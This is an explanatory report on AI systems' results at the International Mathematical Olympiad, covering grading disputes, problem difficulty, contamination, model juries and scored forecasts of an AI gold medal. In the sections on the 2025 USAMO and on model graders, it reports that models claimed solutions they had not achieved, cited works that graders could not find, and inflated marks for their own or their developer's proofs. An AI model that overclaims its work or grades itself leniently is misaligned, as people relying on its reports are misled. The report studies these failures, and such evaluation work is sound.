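Das reported 42 points for Kimi K3, while Cline reported 35 on the same six problems. The two tests used different software around the model and different graders. Either could explain the gap, as could normal variation between runs. Because unofficial totals can differ this much, a single one is weak evidence of how well a model performs.

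GPT-5.6 Sol has the strongest unofficial claim to a perfect score, because Cline says that three other groups have reproduced it, although with different set-ups. The best run cost only about $3, but that excludes the cost of other attempts and of fixing faults in Cline's software.

### The seven perfect human papers

Seven of the 666 human contestants (about 1 per cent) scored 42 in 2026. Three were from China, according to IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026), and two from the United States, according to the Mathematical Association of America. The other three members of the Chinese team, which placed first, scored 38, 36 and 32.

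The median human score was 16, as Cline notes, and the median marks on P3 and P6 were both zero. With their official perfect scores, Huawei's and Xiaohongshu's systems would have tied for first place. NVIDIA's score of 30 would have ranked between 29th and 55th, ahead of more than 90% of contestants.

The comparison has limits even for the official scores. The IMO publishes every contestant's marks, so the 1 per cent is a real success rate. But nobody outside the IMO seems to know how many AI systems entered, so two perfect scores among the three announced official results are weak evidence of how often such systems succeed. Xiaohongshu's system also had software to help it, which the contestants did not.

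People and machines did not always lose points on the same problems. The Chinese contestant who scored 32 got 0 on P2 and full marks on P6, while NVIDIA's system solved P2 but scored only one point on P6. In Cline's test, GLM 5.2 solved P5, on which the median contestant scored 2 out of 7, but scored 0 on P2, P3 and P6.

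## Independent grading and problem difficulty: what a gold score shows

Outsiders can give models the same contest problems and publish every proof and mark. *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post from that year's olympiad, argued that an arbiter outside the AI companies should set and publish the test conditions. It called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", for much the same reasons as the coordinator who objected to the marking at the closing party. National contests raise the same problem. xAI itself marked its Grok 4 model's answers to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), and Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* objected that it did so with little transparency, making comparison difficult.

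MathArena, a project run by researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, has been the closest thing to an independent judge. The researchers test language models on new contests soon after the problems appear.

### The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, tested 11 models on the six USAMO problems, starting within hours of the problems' release. Each model attempted each problem four times, with instructions to write a full proof for human judges.

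The four graders had all been on a national IMO team or reached the final stage of selection for one. The USAMO publishes no marking schemes, so they wrote their own, drawing on solutions from the Art of Problem Solving forums, and practised on three problems from 2024. Two graders then marked each proof independently out of 7. They did not know which model had written it, except for some proofs by five models added later.

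A May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 had the best average total, 12.6 points out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 10.3, o3 got 9.1 and o4-mini got 8.0, and nearly all of these points came from P1 and P4, the easiest problems. The other seven models each averaged 2.0 or less, and only one of their 168 proofs earned full marks.

It is unclear which of these scores is the right baseline for early 2025. Petrov and colleagues count Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about 25 per cent, among the models available before the problems became public. A later MathArena paper puts the best score by a model from before that date at just under 5 per cent, a figure that leaves out Gemini.

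Graders recorded the first serious error in each failed proof, and faulty logic was the most common kind. o3-mini, for example, often labeled essential steps trivial. Models also tended to try the same wrong approach in all four attempts. They almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas people who fail an olympiad problem usually know it. The only notable exceptions were two attempts by o3 at P2.

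Some errors probably came from training on final answers. P5 asked for every positive integer k such that

C(n, 0)ᵏ + C(n, 1)ᵏ + … + C(n, n)ᵏ

is divisible by n + 1 for every positive integer n, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. For n = 2 the sum is 1 + 2ᵏ + 1, which is divisible by 3 only if k is even. The hard part is proving that every even k works for every n. A model called QwQ had concluded that all even numbers qualify, but then gave just the number 2 as its final answer, because it had talked itself into thinking that the answer had to be an integer.

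Models also checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern continued. This can earn the full reward on a final-answer problem, but it isn't a proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro also cited works that the graders could not find in all four of its attempts at P6.

### Public models on the 2025 IMO

For the IMO that July, the project gave each model much more computation. *MathArena* describes how a model wrote 32 proofs for each of the six problems and then judged them against each other in a knockout tournament. Human graders marked only the winner. The team ran this four times for each of six models, so each model wrote 768 proofs, of which graders marked 24.

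| Model | Average points (of 42) | Cost of one run on all six problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.0 | $54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 | $108 |
| o3 | 7.0 | $56 |
| o4-mini | 6.0 | $26 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 | $132 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 2.9 | $15 |

All six scores are below bronze level. GPT-5 came out after the contest, so Gemini's 13.3 is the best score by a model that was public at the time. Grok 4's score is less certain, because Huang and Yang, citing the same project, give it about 9 points.

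After a brief look at some of the 32 raw proofs, one judge guessed that scores would have fallen below 10 per cent, or about 4 points, without the tournament. This rough estimate suggests that selection accounted for most of GPT-5's and Gemini's points. Some rejected proofs read more coherently than the winners but contained more factual errors, so the models were not simply choosing the best-written proof.

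### The same tests a year later

These scores are now far out of date. *Beyond Benchmarks* (MathArena, May 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2 per cent on the 2026 USAMO, or about 41 points out of 42. GPT-5.4 got 95.2 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.4 and the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro 60.7. Contests that require only final answers no longer separate the best models, since GPT-5.5 scores 97 per cent on the AIME.

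The project also arranged for the organisers of the 2025 Putnam to mark models' solutions. The official jury knew that language models had written them. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, running in the search loop from DeepSeekMath-V2, scored 86 per cent, which would have placed it among the top three human participants.

A model can write excellent olympiad proofs and still be unable to tell when a statement is false. To test this, the MathArena team took results from the abstracts of recent research papers, made them false, for instance by reversing an implication, and asked models to prove them. A model passed if it said that the statement was false or that it could not prove it. GPT-5.5 passed 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5.4 38 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 less than 5 per cent. The olympiad doesn't test for this weakness, because any statement it asks contestants to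 prove is true.

### Five manageable problems and a brutal one

Epoch AI's argument that the 2025 golds provided little information relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. The ratings are subjective, but olympiad coaches and contestants respect them. The table lists the ratings beside the average marks of the two best public models in MathArena's test.

| Problem | Subject | Chen's rating | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google's and OpenAI's experimental models |
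|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 7 |
| P2 | Geometry | 20 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7 |
| P3 | Number theory | 25 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 7 |
| P4 | Number theory | 15 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 7 |
| P5 | Algebra | 15 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 7 |
| P6 | Combinatorics | 50 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |

The 2025 paper had only one hard problem instead of the usual two. According to Epoch AI, only one other paper since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or lower, and only two other problems were rated 50, or "brutal" on the difficulty scale.

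AI systems had already solved problems harder than the first five. Google's Deep Think solved a USAMO problem rated 30 in May 2025, and AlphaProof solved a problem rated 40 the year before. A system that solves everything up to 25 and fails at 50 could have its limit almost anywhere in between. For example, one of the problems that AlphaProof failed is rated 35. The public version of Deep Think got it wrong in all six of Epoch's tries, but a different version won gold, so nobody outside Google could say whether the winning system would have solved it.

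P3, the hardest problem that the models solved, shows what Epoch meant by problems that yield to doing the obvious thing. It concerns functions f from positive integers to positive integers such that f(a) divides

bᵃ − f(b)^f(a)

for all a and b. Contestants had to find how large f(n) can be compared with n. The solution proceeds mostly by substitution:

1. Setting a and b both equal to n shows that f(n) divides nⁿ.
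2. Trying prime numbers shows that either f(n) = n for every n, or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p.
3. In the second case, suppose an odd prime p divides f(n). Setting a = n and b = p shows that p divides pⁿ − 1, which is impossible. So f(n) is always a power of 2.
4. A closer look at that power gives f(n) ≤ 4n, and an example shows that f(n) can equal 4n.

The experimental models' proofs follow this path with small variations.

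The obvious reply to Epoch AI is that a general language model won gold, whereas AlphaProof could only write formal proofs. Epoch had written before the contest that a medal for a language model would mean such models were getting better at proofs, where AlphaProof was well ahead. The medal did show this progress, since public models had done badly on the USAMO's proofs only four months earlier.

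Alexander Wei of OpenAI used a different measure of difficulty, the time top human solvers need. In his announcement, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, he estimated this at about 0.1 minutes per problem for GSM8K (grade-school math), 1 minute for MATH, 10 minutes for the AIME and 100 minutes for the IMO. By this measure, gold was a tenfold advance on the AIME. But Wei's IMO figure is an average across the contest, and the five solved problems were easier than usual.

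Epoch thought the real achievement was reliability. Google's and OpenAI's models could submit only one answer to each problem, and each model's five proofs had no logical gaps. A system with a 50 per cent chance of solving each of five problems would solve all five only about 3 per cent of the time, assuming independence. With a 90 per cent chance on each, it would still solve all five only about 59 per cent of the time.

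Human difficulty ratings also understate what the models did on P1 and P2. Chen rated P1 the easiest problem on the exam, yet no public model solved it in MathArena's test, and none averaged more than 0.3 points on P2. The experimental models solved both problems, which the public models could not do even when the best of 32 attempts was selected. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro did solve both with Huang and Yang's checking and revision. Epoch therefore seems right that the ability already existed in an unreliable form, though nobody had shown it on these two problems.

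### Whether the 2026 paper closes the gap

In 2026, Huawei's and Xiaohongshu's systems officially scored 42, the maximum, so there was no unsolved problem to indicate the upper limit of their ability. The scores show that the systems can solve problems as hard as P3 and P6, so how much they reveal about the systems' ability depends on how hard those two problems were.

The table compares the human medians with the average marks of the eight models in Cline's unofficial test, which used each model's best attempt at each problem.

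| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human median | 7 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Average of eight models | 7.0 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 3.4 |

A median of 0 doesn't distinguish a hard problem from an extremely hard one, because most contestants score little or nothing on both. The number of complete solutions is a better guide. Seven contestants had perfect papers in 2026, and the Chinese contestant who scored 32 also solved P6, so at least eight people solved it. Six people solved P6 in 2025 and five did in 2024. The 2026 problem may therefore have been about as hard as those two, but if many more than eight people solved it, it was a good deal easier.

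The 2026 exam also tested the middle of the difficulty range better. The medians on P2 and P5 were only 1 and 2, and the gold cutoff fell from 35 to 29. NVIDIA's system got full marks on both of those problems and 1 point each on P3 and P6. These scores locate its limit more precisely than the 2025 results did for Google's or OpenAI's systems. The systems with perfect scores very probably have an ability well above a rating of 25, but their results don't establish that they can reliably solve problems rated 50.

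Any such estimate has to allow for differences in which problems are hard for people and for machines. In Cline's test, P5 was about as easy for the models as P4, although the median contestant scored 7 on P4 and only 2 on P5. P2 was nearly as hard for the models as P3 and P6.

### Fresh problems, leaked solutions and unpublished sets

New contest problems are a strong test because existing models cannot have trained on their solutions. To measure how much older problems inflate models' scores, the MathArena team compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, using human results to adjust for any difference in difficulty. A model that matches the top tenth of contestants in 2025 should also match roughly the top tenth in 2024.

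Most models did 10 to 20 percentage points better on the 2024 paper than predicted. A preview version of QwQ beat the prediction by nearly 60 points. The difference was much smaller for the HMMT, a less prominent contest whose problems are less likely to be in training data.

New competition problems sometimes resemble existing ones. The team found online versions similar to eight of the 30 problems from the 2025 AIME and one of the 30 from that year's HMMT. These were mostly easier problems and didn't change the overall results.

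A developer could in theory train a private model on new contest problems before outsiders test it. MathArena usually runs its tests within hours or a few days of a contest, which the team considers too soon for developers to retrain a model.

Scores on the 2025 IMO are weaker evidence for newer models, because the solutions have been online since July 2025. LLM Stats' *IMO 2025*, a leaderboard page, lists a later model, MiniMax M3, at 35 points, the same as Google and OpenAI scored. But MiniMax M3 may have trained on the solutions, and language models graded its answers. SU-01 and Nemotron-Cascade 2, both from 2026, may also have trained on the solutions. SU-01's 35 points on the 2026 USAMO are better evidence than its 35 on the 2025 IMO.

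Unpublished problems avoid this difficulty for a while. Twenty of NVIDIA's 30 development problems were new and came from Nemotron-IMO-Bench, a set of 200 that Moshkov and colleagues created with Titu Andreescu. Running the full search on all 200 would have cost too much. The combined system solved at least 23 of the 30 development problems, by the outside panel's marking. Even if those 23 included all ten published problems, the system solved at least 13 of the 20 new ones, which recalled solutions can't explain.

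The 20 problems are not a neutral sample, however, because NVIDIA chose them partly by how hard they were for its own general release. It also tuned its search on the same set. The company has published all 200 problems, so future models may train on them.

Google DeepMind's gold-level model earned 65.7 per cent, by human marking, on the advanced proofs in IMO-ProofBench, part of the company's IMO-Bench collection. It had earned 83 per cent at the 2025 olympiad. The lower score fits Epoch's view that the olympiad paper was fairly easy. The best model from outside the Gemini family earned 23.3 per cent on the advanced proofs.

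### When models mark the proofs

In 2025, language models were poor substitutes for human graders. Petrov and colleagues had three models mark the USAMO proofs and gave each model a marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of a marked proof. Human graders had given o3-mini's proofs an average total of 0.9 points, but o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5. It gave QwQ's proofs 23.8 points, compared with 1.2 from the human graders, perhaps because QwQ's simple solutions were easy to follow.

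o4-mini was much closer to the human marks but favoured models from OpenAI, its own developer. On average, it gave the four OpenAI models 8.5 points too many and the other seven 2.8 too many. That may not be loyalty to a family of models. The human graders noticed that OpenAI's models generally wrote more clearly, and a weak judge might mistake clear writing for sound reasoning.

For the 2026 USAMO, MathArena used a jury of three models and then had people review every solution. Moshkov and colleagues describe the jury's procedure, which they adapted for their own tests. Each model marks the proof separately. If the marks are within two points of each other, the lowest counts. Otherwise the models read each other's assessments and mark the proof again, and the lowest new mark counts.

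| Who marked | GPT-5.4's proofs | Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs | Claude Opus 4.6's proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury, after human review | 95.2% | 74.4% | 47.0% |
| Jury | 95.2% | 73.8% | 46.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 95.2% | 85.7% | 66.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 95.8% | 80.4% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 95.8% | 74.4% | 47.0% |

The jury's scores were within 0.6 percentage points of the reviewed scores for all three models, and so were GPT-5.4's alone. Gemini scored Claude's proofs 19 percentage points too high, equivalent to 8 points on a 42-point paper. It was less generous to its own proofs, so bias towards its own work can't fully explain the error. A lenient judge can overmark weak proofs by more than strong ones. For the same reason, GPT-5.4's accurate marking of its own nearly perfect proofs doesn't show that it would mark its failed proofs accurately.

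The agreement may look a little better than it was, because the human graders reviewed the automatic grades instead of marking the work completely separately. Marking is also harder without a scheme. NVIDIA's outside panel, which used a version of the same procedure, had no scheme or reference solution and gave too much credit for the unfinished work on P3 and P6. Model juries therefore seem fairly dependable with a good marking scheme, but less so when a medal depends on partial credit.

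## Recorded forecasts and how they scored

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known forecasts of an IMO gold, more than three and a half years before it happened. They had been arguing about how AI progress would unfold and wanted a question they disagreed on that would soon have an answer.

### Eight per cent against sixteen

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, posted in February 2022, Christiano defined the event to be forecast: an AI built before the contest could win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge. He first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach, but within a week, after looking up past problems and medal cutoffs, he settled on a probability of 8 per cent. Yudkowsky said "at least 16%".

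Yudkowsky noticed that the Grand Challenge also required developers to publish their system before the first day of the IMO. He called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and restated his forecast to be about whether the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. The change mattered because both systems that reached gold in July 2025 were private and so did not meet the publication requirement.

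A common way to score a forecast is the squared error:

(outcome − probability)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not

Lower scores are better. Christiano scored (1 − 0.08)², or 0.85, and Yudkowsky scored (1 − 0.16)², or 0.71. Both did much worse than someone who always says 50 per cent, who would score 0.25.

Yudkowsky thought gold twice as likely as Christiano did, but squared error gives them similar scores. Christiano had proposed a different measure in advance, based on the ratio of their probabilities. Yudkowsky would get log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08), or exactly one bit, if the event happened. Christiano would get log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit, if it didn't. Under this measure, Yudkowsky had the higher expected score if the chance of gold was above roughly 12 per cent.

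One bit means an observer who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. A commenter objected that this was far too strong for a disagreement neither had put much effort into, and suggested a factor closer to 1.05. Christiano basically agreed and moved the claim to a footnote.

Other readers were more optimistic than either of them. One put the chance of gold at 30 per cent, suspecting that it would be easier than most people thought. Another sided with Yudkowsky and believed that most people working in deep learning would put the chance above 16 per cent.

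Christiano also wrote down how a gold would change his other beliefs. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 (AI that changes the world on something like the scale of the industrial revolution) might rise from 25 to 40 per cent, and his probability of a sudden "hard takeoff" from 30 to 50. He gave a gold an 8 per cent chance, so if his estimates were consistent, the absence of a gold would have lowered his probability of transformative AI only slightly, from 25 to about 23.7 per cent.

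Before the 2025 contest, Christiano set out detailed terms for conceding. He posted them on the play-money prediction market Manifold, in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question about the bet. The system had to reach the gold line through complete solutions alone, working no more than four and a half hours a day. Its developers could not adjust it after seeing the problems, or make a hundred full attempts and report the best. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

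These terms made the dispute over OpenAI's graders mostly irrelevant to the bet. Google's and OpenAI's models had each fully solved five problems, which was enough without partial credit, and Christiano confirmed that the event had occurred. NVIDIA's official gold in 2026 would not have met these terms, because its four complete solutions were worth 28 points and the gold cutoff was 29.

### The hardest problem

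Christiano also gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem on one of the same four papers. Under his rule, the hardest problem was P3 in 2024, which AlphaProof failed to solve, and P6 in 2025, which Google's and OpenAI's models failed to solve. There was no competitive AI attempt in 2022 or 2023. On the public record, therefore, the event did not occur, and his squared error was 0.0016.

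He would probably have been safe even under a simpler rule that always chose P6, which AlphaProof solved in 2024, because the forecast included the contest time limit and Google's systems had taken up to three days on some of that year's problems.

Christiano's readers disagreed about which of his two events was more likely. One would have bet that an AI would solve the "hardest problem" before it won gold, because the committee might choose a final problem that happened to be easy for machines. The Romanian juror thought gold was much more likely because a system could collect points on other problems, and gold did come first.

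This combination also affects how much Christiano should have changed his mind. He had said that if AI won gold without solving the hardest problem, he would update in the same direction but somewhat less. He had also given bronze or silver a probability of roughly 20 per cent and said he would not update on either, so the silver-level score of 2024 was not evidence for his view or Yudkowsky's.

### A $500 bet, a tournament and a contest on MATH

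In May 2023, azsantosk bet Michael Vassar $500 that AI would win IMO gold by 2026. They made the bet on Twitter, with the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz to settle any dispute. The terms followed a question on Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts. They required the system to take the most recent IMO but allowed training on older problems. The only change was that a closed system would count, so the results of July 2025 should have won azsantosk the bet before the deadline.

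A larger set of forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts in the subjects concerned, and others were superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

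One question was when an AI would win IMO gold. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome. It also gives the results for three benchmarks, including MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and QuALITY, which tests the understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
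|---|---|---|
| IMO gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' figure for gold is almost the same as Christiano's. The superforecasters were far more sceptical, although they had seen at least as much progress as Christiano had when he wrote. On the IMO question alone, the experts scored almost two bits better than the superforecasters, because the ratio of their probabilities was 8.6 to 2.3.

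Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. So the superforecasters were not doubtful about every technology, and the experts' greater confidence in progress made their forecasts less accurate when progress was slow.

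Individual participants in both groups also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions suited such formulas because they were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

Forecasts of MATH scores were already proving too low before that tournament. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised forecasts of AI progress on the platform Hypermind. A comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* links to a review of the first year and notes that MATH scores had risen far faster than the forecasters predicted.

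Steinhardt also asked his doctoral student, Alexander Wei, for a forecast. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* recounts that Wei predicted a score of 30 per cent on MATH by July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic. Minerva passed that score three years early. In July 2025 Wei, who had led OpenAI's work on the IMO, announced its IMO gold.

### Why the market fell before the gold

Manifold's question opened soon after Christiano's post in 2022, and its early prices were erratic. One trader found the price at 58 per cent and bet it down to 40. The trader thought the bet was a bargain but expected the money to be locked up for years. Manifold's staff acknowledged this problem. Traders have little reason to correct a price if they can use the money on questions that resolve sooner. The market's early prices are therefore poor evidence of what informed people believed.

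The price in the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* rose after AlphaProof's silver-level score in July 2024 and OpenAI's release of its first reasoning model that autumn. It was between 81 and 85 per cent in early 2025 and still about 82 per cent in late May, but fell to 45 per cent by around 12 July. By one account it had dropped to about 26 per cent just before OpenAI's announcement on 19 July, though another observer remembered a figure nearer 40. It then jumped to 93 per cent, and the question resolved YES once Christiano confirmed the result.

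The most familiar reasons for doubt can't explain the fall, because traders already knew them when the price was high. In *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a sceptic pointed out that AI could not do combinatorics, that AlphaProof had arguably been lucky with P6, and that it had needed days instead of hours. Public models had already done badly on proofs at the USA Mathematical Olympiad in March.

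The question's terms seem to have changed. In the spring, traders were still unsure whether a system could qualify by solving the 2024 paper, or by attempting the 2025 paper months after the contest. One trader noticed that the question was trading well above others about the 2025 IMO. Christiano had said briefly that he would judge only the 2025 contest, and he apparently added a long statement of terms between late May and mid-July. It excluded systems built after the contest and looked unfavourably on any company that did not say how long its system had run. The 82 per cent probably reflected, in part, bets on a lenient ruling.

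Traders were also waiting for news, but the contest passed without any announcement. Before it, Epoch AI had been surprised to hear so little about AlphaProof since the previous olympiad, and thought Google might have stopped investing in it. The day before OpenAI's post, people were discussing how badly public models had done on the 2025 problems, with the best averaging about 13 points.

A simple calculation shows how much silence can matter. Suppose the chance of a gold is 45 per cent, and a developer that has one would announce it within a few days half the time. After those few days without news, the chance falls to

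(0.45 × 0.5) ÷ (0.45 × 0.5 + 0.55) = 0.29

which is close to the lowest reported price. But according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, the companies cooperating with the IMO had agreed on 16 July to say nothing until the 28th. If that reduces the chance of an early announcement to one in ten, silence lowers the probability only to 42 per cent. Few traders can have known about the agreement, so many of them probably treated an embargo as a sign of failure.

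### Epoch AI and the people at OpenAI

Shortly before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI published several forecasts with its reasons:

- a 70 per cent chance that AlphaProof would win gold, if Google released its results
- a 60 per cent chance that at least one language model would get three problems, "and thus either a bronze or silver medal"
- a 5 per cent chance that a language model would solve P3 or P6, or produce a qualitatively creative solution
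- a 5 per cent chance that AlphaProof would impress with its creativity.

The two forecasts about AlphaProof cannot be scored, because Google announced a result for Gemini Deep Think instead. According to a footnote, the 70 per cent was meant for Google's best system of this kind, whether or not the company released the results, and nobody outside Google can check that. Epoch thought its reasoning broadly applied to any system designed for formal proofs. Harmonic's Aristotle reached gold level on the 2025 problems with proofs in Lean, which supports the forecast but does not settle it.

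The second forecast was right if "three problems" means at least three, since two language models each solved five. On that reading, its squared error was 0.16. But the mention of bronze or silver shows that Epoch did not expect a language model to win gold.

The third forecast was wrong because both models solved P3. Its squared error was 0.90, the worst of the set. Epoch later argued that P3 was easier than usual for its position on the paper, and that the models solved it without much creativity. So the models met the part of the wording about problem numbers, but probably not the part about creativity, which interested Epoch more.

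Epoch AI wrote in advance that solving P3 or P6 would represent at least "a leap forward" in the models' ability to write proofs. Afterwards, it concluded that the gold medals gave little information about progress in AI capabilities. The difficulty ratings partly support the later judgement, but the earlier one has the advantage that Epoch made it before knowing the result.

People inside OpenAI were also unsure, according to Sequoia Capital's interview. In Wei's first week at the company, Noam Brown asked him when a model would win IMO gold, and Wei thought 2025 was "really unlikely". About two months before the contest, Brown wanted to bet on gold and discussed odds with another researcher, who would gladly have bet against it at two to one, which implies a probability below one third, but decided that betting against the team would be bad for morale. Sheryl Hsu, the third member of the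 core team, recalled that the model still had to improve quite a bit a month or two before the contest.

By the time of the contest, Wei thought they had a strong but not certain chance, because some exam papers would suit the model and others would not. Brown said afterwards, in a statement Willison preserved, that the result surprised even many researchers at OpenAI. Traders who put the chance at 26 or 45 per cent in July were therefore not far from what a well-placed insider had believed in May.

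### One medal, several answers

Whether a forecast of "AI gold in 2025" came true depended on the exact terms of the question. Those terms differed between sites and even within the same site, so traders could agree completely about what AI systems would do and still expect their questions to resolve differently.

| Question | Condition beyond a gold-level score | Recorded price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
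| Manifold, any IMO by the end of 2025 | Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges it | 45% in mid-July 2025 | YES |
| Manifold, model accessible before the contest | The public could already use the model | Not known | NO |
| Manifold, model published before the contest | The model was available, or a paper described it in detail | 12% | Not known |
| Polymarket, gold by the end of 2025 | The Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize shows that an AI has won | 0.1 cents for Yes in the last trades | Almost certainly No |
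| Kalshi, gold before 2026 | The Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets verify it | About 30 cents for Yes in spring 2025 | Not known |

Polymarket and Kalshi are real-money betting sites where a Yes share pays a dollar if the event happens. *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, a record of the Polymarket question, shows about $1 million in trades by 929 traders. The headline condition was that any AI get a gold medal, but the rules named the Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize as the sources for deciding the outcome, and both require a public model. A trader who bought Yes because they correctly expected Google or OpenAI to reach gold almost certainly lost the money.

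Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year* had a similar rule. Its price was 30 cents at about the same time as Manifold's was about 80 per cent. Much of the gap could be the chance that a private model would win but the named organisations would not certify it. A third Manifold question, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, required human time limits and a report within a month, and traded at 52 per cent at some point before the contest.

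The market on public models, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal*, was harder to settle. Its creator resolved it NO on 29 July, relying on MathArena's tests. By then Huang and Yang had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public model, could solve five of the problems inside their loop. The creator did not believe that a prompting strategy devised without knowledge of the solutions could close such a large gap, but promised to pay YES bettors twice their lost winnings if the same strategy and models reached or nearly reached gold on the 2026 problems.

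This was a reasonable ruling on that day's evidence, especially as Huang and Yang's first version included hints. It looked less secure once the loop had worked without hints and done well on a university contest held after the release of its code. The offer concerns a more specific test, on the 2026 IMO. The 12 per cent forecast on the similar question *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* would look either sensible or badly wrong, depending on whether such a loop counts as part of the model.

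The longest-running question was Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), which opened in March 2021. In October 2024, its median forecast was July 2026, with the middle half of the forecasts running from March 2025 to October 2028. A year later, after the two private golds, the median was 15 August 2026. Those golds settled Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet but hardly changed this forecast, except perhaps to push it past one more contest.

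In March 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* was 21 November 2025. By November, it had slipped to 24 July 2026. A related question about the programming olympiad, qumeric's (2022) *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad*, resolved as of 3 February 2025, almost ten months before the forecasters' median date.

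The last known estimate for Metaculus's open-source question is from November 2025, when the question was still unresolved and the median forecast was 28 August 2026. Metaculus may have resolved it since then. DeepSeekMath-V2 and SU-01 arguably qualify because of their scores on the 2025 problems, but their solutions were not officially marked.

NVIDIA's official gold in 2026 is a better claim. The remaining doubt is about timing, because two of the system's three models became public only with the report on the contest. The entry would not count under the Grand Challenge's rule. If release after the contest is enough, the answer is July 2026, the same month as the median forecast from October 2024.

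### Judging a forecaster by one result

The table lists the main probability forecasts whose outcomes are clear. The dates matter as much as the scores, because a trader in May 2025 had seen three more years of progress than Christiano had.

| Forecast | Made in | Probability | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold by 2025, superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% | Yes | 0.95 |
| Gold by 2025, Christiano | 2021 | 8% | Yes | 0.85 |
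| Gold by 2025, tournament experts | 2022 | 8.6% | Yes | 0.84 |
| Gold by 2025, Yudkowsky | 2021 | 16% | Yes | 0.71 |
| Gold by 2025, Manifold | May 2025 | 82% | Yes | 0.03 |
| Gold by 2025, Manifold | Mid-July 2025 | 45% | Yes | 0.30 |
| Hardest problem by 2025, Christiano | 2021 | 4% | No | 0.002 |
| Three problems by a language model, Epoch AI | 2025 | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| P3, P6 or a creative solution by a language model, Epoch AI | 2025 | 5% | Yes | 0.90 |

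When an event happens, whoever gave it the highest probability always gets the best score, even if the forecast was reckless. A forecast of 99 per cent in 2021 would have beaten everyone in the table, but nobody then had evidence to justify such confidence. The gold also doesn't prove that 8 per cent was a mistake, because events with an 8 per cent chance should happen about one time in twelve. We would need dozens of a forecaster's 8 per cent forecasts to find out whether they are too low.

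Several questions are more informative than one, but only if they are reasonably independent. Multiplying the ratios for the tournament's four AI questions gives odds of 65 to 1, or about six bits, in favor of the experts over the superforecasters. This is a large overstatement, because all four outcomes depended on language models improving faster than expected. A person who was wrong about that was likely to be wrong on every question.

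The choice of question can also mislead. Yudkowsky wrote that the IMO came up after he had named several things he thought were more likely in Christiano's picture of the future than in his own, such as the world economy doubling in a four-year period. Those questions could take decades to settle. Christiano later said that his snap judgement had suffered because Yudkowsky had picked the point on which they disagreed most. He attributed only part of the error to this, and conceded that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

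His reasoning was more accurate than his numerical forecast in one respect. He had thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard, ad hoc combinatorics problems, and none did in 2025. But he had also expected that any gold would probably come from a traditional theorem prover in a year when the gold cutoff was 28 or less. Language models reached gold in 2025, when the cutoff was 35.

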